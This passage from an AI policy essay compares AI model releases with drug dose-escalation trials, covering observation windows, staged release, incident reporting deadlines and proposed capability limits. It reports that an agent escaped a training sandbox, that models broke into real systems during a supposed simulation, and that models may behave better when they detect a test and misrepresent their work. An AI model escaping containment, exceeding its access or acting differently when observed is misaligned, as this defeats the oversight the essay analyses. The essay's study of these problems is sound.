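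Each day that a failure in a released model goes undetected, more people are exposed to it. At 500 million conversations a week, the one-in-a-million failure discussed above would occur about 500 times a week. If the developer noticed and fixed it in three days, as OpenAI nearly managed with GPT-4o, it would occur about 210 times. If that took ten weeks, about as long as Anthropic took to discover the police tip, it would occur 5,000 times.

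Sycophancy was easy to notice because it affected ordinary conversations and users complained in public. A user who receives a plausible but false answer may never realise it is false, and someone slowly becoming dependent on a chatbot may not want to complain. Developers therefore have to look for such harms in their own records. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch this kind of behaviour. It is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

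## Applying observation windows to AI releases

A developer could treat each AI release as one step in a dose-escalation trial. It would open the model to a small group, watch for a fixed period, and widen access or release a more capable model only if nothing serious had happened. Developers already follow parts of this sequence, but the fixed observation period is the least developed part. Researchers have also proposed basing AI oversight on drug regulation.

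### Proposals based on drug regulation

Calls for an "FDA for AI" became common in 2023. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) notes that industry leaders and regulators both wanted more scrutiny of products before they reached the market. At a British summit in 2023, major developers agreed in principle to pre-release testing of certain models.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) considers how the FDA's methods could apply to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many other products run on. It notes that the FDA approves test protocols as well as judging results. Before a test began, an AI regulator with that power could ask what the developer planned to measure and for how long. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, and an outside reviewer might have noticed that.

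The AI Now Institute, an American research group, sees a clear advantage in review before sale because the manufacturer has to prove that a product is safe, rather than the public having to prove that it caused harm. Its *What Does the FDA Do?* adds that enforcement often comes too late to repair the damage. But AI Now Institute (2024) also calls the broad analogy with drugs "a blunt instrument" and argues that the FDA's approach suits finished applications best, because a definite use makes safety and effectiveness easier to test. For foundation models, it expects "potentially intractable challenges".

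An observation window is harder to set for a general AI model than for one with a specific use. The developer of a chatbot for people with diabetes could list the dangerous answers in advance and base the window on how quickly bad advice about insulin causes harm. The developer of a general model has no single list or period to work from, because students, programmers and criminals may all use it.

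### The parts of a trial and their equivalents

The comparison in this table does not come from either institute.

| Part of the trial | Closest equivalent in an AI release | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | The model's capability and how freely people can use it | No single scale, and it can change after release |
| Cohort | The first users, such as staff or invited customers | Users share methods, and the harm can reach other people |
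| Observation window | A fixed period of limited access | Harms run on several different clocks |
| DLT | An incident, listed in advance, that blocks the next step | Developers may not notice it |
| Target toxicity rate | The rate of incidents that the developer accepts | Close to zero for the worst harms |
| Pending patient | A released model, or a user, still under observation | Each model is different |
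| Stopping rule | A condition for pausing or withdrawing a release | Nobody can recall published weights |

The dose is hard to define for AI models because no unit ranks them reliably, as milligrams do for amounts of a drug. One candidate is the amount of computation used in training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites a statement by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a rule based on training computation could miss some of the most capable models.

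It is also unclear who or what corresponds to the patient. If the harm is emotional dependence, each user is a patient, and a developer can follow millions of them. If the harm is a dangerous capability that someone discovers after release, the model is the better equivalent, because one discovery applies to every copy. Each model then counts as one patient, so a developer has only a handful of them, each at a different dose.

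### Staged release

Staged release means opening an AI system to progressively larger or less restricted groups of users. An early case, OpenAI's 2019 release of the text generator GPT-2, looked much like dose escalation. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February but published only a version with 124 million weights. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion followed in May, August and November. Each was roughly two to three times the size of the one before, and the proportional increases got smaller, as dose increases do in a traditional trial.

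OpenAI watched for misuse between releases and said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of it. This was weak reassurance, because people ran the published models on their own computers, where OpenAI could not see what they did.

Companies can also stage access to a single model, starting with their own staff. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the purpose of the release pause is to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

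Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, by contrast, halted work on its strongest models in September because an agent had broken out of a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it.

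Dose-escalation trials have both kinds of pause, but the protocol usually states beforehand what will trigger a pause and what evidence will end it. Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, which leaves the company to decide when it has done enough.

### Retesting intervals and reporting deadlines

Many developers have published safety frameworks that describe how and when they will test for dangerous capabilities and how the results affect release decisions, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Some developers have set intervals between tests. In the first version of its framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test again after every sixfold increase in effective training computation and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 policy used a fourfold increase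 and six months.

These intervals resemble scheduled clinic visits. They set the longest time a developer should go between tests, but they do not stop it from releasing another model before the next one.

SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. Both deadlines start only once the developer knows about the incident.

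The false police tip described earlier would probably not count as a critical incident, but it shows how little a deadline can do about detection delay. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to call the police. Nine days would meet a 15-day deadline but miss a 72-hour one, and neither deadline would have made Anthropic discover the tip sooner.

Drug trials have separate rules for reporting adverse reactions and for observing patients. In the United States, a company must report a suspected adverse reaction that is serious and unexpected within 15 days, or within seven if it is fatal or life-threatening. The trial protocol sets how long investigators must observe patients before raising the dose. An AI law could likewise require both prompt reporting and a minimum observation period, since a short reporting deadline cannot replace the observation period.

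### Several models pending at once

Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, as the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis noted. If the releases were evenly spaced and each model had a 90-day observation window, the first three would have completed 49, 33 and 16 days of their windows when the fourth came out. If each model had to finish its window before the next was released, the fourth would come out 270 days after the first instead of 49.

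Models inside a company can overlap in the same way. According to 机器之心, charts that Anthropic published in December 2026 show three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. A 90-day observation window that opened in September would still have been open for most or all of November.

A developer might try to give pending models partial weight, as the TITE-CRM does for pending patients. The table shows the weights for the four releases under three assumptions about when harms appear.

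| Model | Days observed | Harms spread evenly | 80% in the first two weeks | 80% in the last 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| Second | 33 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Third | 16 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.3 |

Depending on when harms appear, the same follow-up could count as two and a half fully observed models or as a third of one. Cancer investigators have the same difficulty but can at least consult data on related drugs, whereas AI developers have no comparable record of when harms appear after release.

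They could start building one from past releases, but it would be biased towards early harms, because slow ones have not yet appeared in recent models. Older models may also be a poor guide. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

Four models are a small sample, even with perfect weights. If all four completed their windows without causing serious harm, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the share of such models that cause serious harm would still be 53 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/4)). This calculation assumes that the four are equally risky, which is unlikely if each is more capable than the last.

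The best-case and worst-case check needs no assumption about when harm appears. The developer asks whether harm from any pending model would change its decision about the next release. If a single serious incident is enough to block a release, the answer is yes as long as any model is pending, so the check causes the same delays as a complete-data design.

### Three clocks

Partial follow-up is more useful when the developer measures it in units that suit the harm.

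For rare failures, the observation window should be measured in conversations rather than days. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations will probably appear within 3 million. If each person has one conversation a day, 10,000 testers would take 300 days to reach that number, while a million users would take three days. A rule that counted only days would treat the two releases as equally tested after the same period, although one had produced 100 times as much evidence. Counting conversations solves that problem, provided the developer would recognise the failure and the early users behave like later ones.

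For emotional dependence, the unit is the time each person has spent using the system. The methods from drug trials carry over best here. Users join on different dates and many leave, but a developer could count each user's incomplete follow-up and might even learn the distribution of onset times. At the rate of heightened attachment that OpenAI estimated, a million users would include about 1,500 cases, compared with a handful of DLTs in a phase I trial. The developer would still need a comparison group to find out how many of those cases were related to the chatbot.

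Capabilities that appear after release follow no fixed schedule, because they depend on when somebody builds a better scaffold or finds a new method, and on when the price of computation falls. Three months without a new capability may mean that the model has few left to find, or that nobody has tried the right approach. A developer therefore has no sound basis for giving a model half credit after 45 days of a 90-day window.

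### A dose that changes during the window

A patient in a trial receives a known dose on a known schedule, but an AI model may change several times while the developer is observing it. For example, at the rate OpenAI updated its Codex tool, a 90-day window would cover about 159 versions of the software around the model.

A workable rule would probably restart the observation window after changes to the model's weights and after changes that let it act in new ways, such as giving it access to email, but not after minor software changes. No model would ever complete the window if every change restarted it, but without any restarts, a developer could complete it and then release an update as harmful as the GPT-4o one with no new observation.

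The olaparib trial stopped counting a patient's follow-up once the patient no longer took most of the planned dose. An AI developer could similarly count only the time during which people used the current version with the tools and permissions the developer planned to offer more widely.

### Users who influence one another

The statistics of a phase I trial treat patients as independent. At a given dose, one patient's liver injury does not make another's more likely. Users of an AI model, however, copy each other. If someone finds a way round a safeguard and posts it online, thousands of people can use it the same day. A limited release may therefore show no misuse for weeks and then a great deal at once.

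This also means that a large number of users provides less evidence than it seems to. Statisticians allow for it by dividing the sample size by the design effect:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of users, m is the size of the groups in which users influence each other, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of people in the same group. With a million users in groups of 1,000 and a correlation of only 0.01, the effective sample is about 91,000. If none of the million users experienced a particular harm, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate at about 33 per million instead of 3 per million.

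The first users are also unlikely to be typical. Phase I trials exclude people who are too ill to take part, and a limited AI release may exclude those most likely to misuse the model. If invited customers caused no harm during the observation window, the developer would still have little evidence about what criminals would do with the model. The victims of a cyberattack may not be users, in which case they have not agreed to take part and the developer has no list of them to follow up.

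### Models that recognise a test

A drug has the same chemical effect whether or not the patient is in a trial, but an AI model's behaviour can depend on what it infers about its situation. Some models write in their reasoning that they suspect they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a longer test may just produce more good behaviour.

Suppose a model misrepresents its work in 2 percent of ordinary tasks but never in a test it detects, and it detects 90 percent of tests. The failure rate in testing is then 0.2 percent. A developer who ran 150 tests would have a 74 percent chance of seeing no failures, compared with 5 percent if the model could not detect tests. The developer would need about 1,500 tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, and would still underestimate the true rate tenfold.

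It is uncertain how much this matters in current models, since Hsu and Arnesen's results are mixed. Models can also make the opposite mistake, as in the Anthropic incidents, where they broke into real systems during a supposed simulation.

One of the better arguments for an observation window is that a model in real use has fewer clues that anyone is assessing it, because the conversations are real. This advantage would shrink if the limited release had obvious signs of assessment, such as special instructions or unusual monitoring software.

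### OpenAI's proposed capability limits

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Before going beyond each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

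The limits work like dose levels, and the safeguards work like the trial results that allow a dose increase. But the proposal makes progress depend on evidence rather than elapsed time. It also does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

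In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures. But he pointed out that perplexity covers only the first stage of training and does not reflect reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. He argued that a limit based on perplexity would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Perplexity has the same weakness as the number of milligrams in a ceritinib tablet, because the drug's effect also depends on what the patient takes with it.

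### The case for a minimum wait between steps

A minimum wait would not depend on anyone's judgement of whether the safeguards were good enough, and an auditor can check a date much more easily than a safety argument. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. He expects that, under commercial pressure, weak cases will pass and companies will continue with "a stamp of approval". He is criticising rules that require companies to convince auditors that their models are safe, but his criticism applies equally to Altman and Brockman's condition.

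Pre-release tests are also becoming less informative. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that companies justify releases partly by citing an upper limit on a model's risk. When a model solves nearly every task in a test, the result no longer provides one, so evidence from actual use becomes more valuable.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, included speed limits among five principles for AI legislation. He suggested an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days in which a significantly more capable model could not help to improve future ones. Anthropic has already adopted a wait, which will start at 14 days. Such a wait is closer to a stagger interval than to an observation window, because it delays one use of the model and does not require anyone to look for harm. But people could use the model for other purposes during the wait, and the developer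 could learn from that use.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the idea and estimated how much time it would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much greater slowdown. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume the rule stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Wait for each new model | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
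|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Under the same model, Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial". A wait repeated with every model gains more time than a single delay.

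### The case against

A longer wait between AI releases can make each step in capability larger. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If development continued internally at that rate, task length would increase by about 11 percent per release for a developer that released a model every 16 days, and by about 77 percent for one that waited 90 days. In a drug trial, waiting longer does not change the next dose. A rule for AI releases would therefore need to limit the size of each step as well as the time between steps. Altman and Brockman's capability limits could limit step size if developers found a better measure than perplexity.

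Stopping the research too would avoid this, but possibly only for a while. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests that a developer resuming after a pause would probably fall somewhere between continuing at its old rate and fully catching up to where it would have been. The more the developer catches up, the less the pause achieves and the faster progress is afterward.

Competitors may not wait either. OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and argues that shared rules would keep cautious developers from falling behind. It also expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier, and describes a limited period in which defenders can use the best models to prepare. A wait that kept the models from defenders would use up some of that period, but a staged release would avoid this by starting with them.

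Another weakness of a fixed wait is that its length may be wrong. felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, argues that nobody can time a pause precisely and prefers measures that can be tightened or loosened as evidence arrives. Amodei's proposal partly meets this objection by letting an agency lengthen the wait. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, compare such waits with a cap on the share of computing power used for capabilities research. They judge the cap equally good or slightly better, and would combine the two if politics allowed.

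Extra safety research may also reduce risk more than delay does. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to develop, but it also prolongs exposure to the risks at each level of capability. In one version of the model, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early on reduces it to 51 percent, within one percentage point of the result under the best rule tested that also slows capability research. These results depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured well, but they are a reason to ask what a developer would do with the extra time before a release.

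These objections count most heavily against a wait in which nobody uses the model or examines the records, because it only adds delay. A minimum wait is easier to defend if the developer first states which incidents would block the next step, how many conversations it needs to observe and how often it will search its records. The speed of those searches should affect the length of the wait. A 14-day period would have ended 58 days before Anthropic discovered the police tip, and a 60-day period would have ended 12 days before. A company that searches its records every night could justify a much shorter wait than one that searches every quarter.
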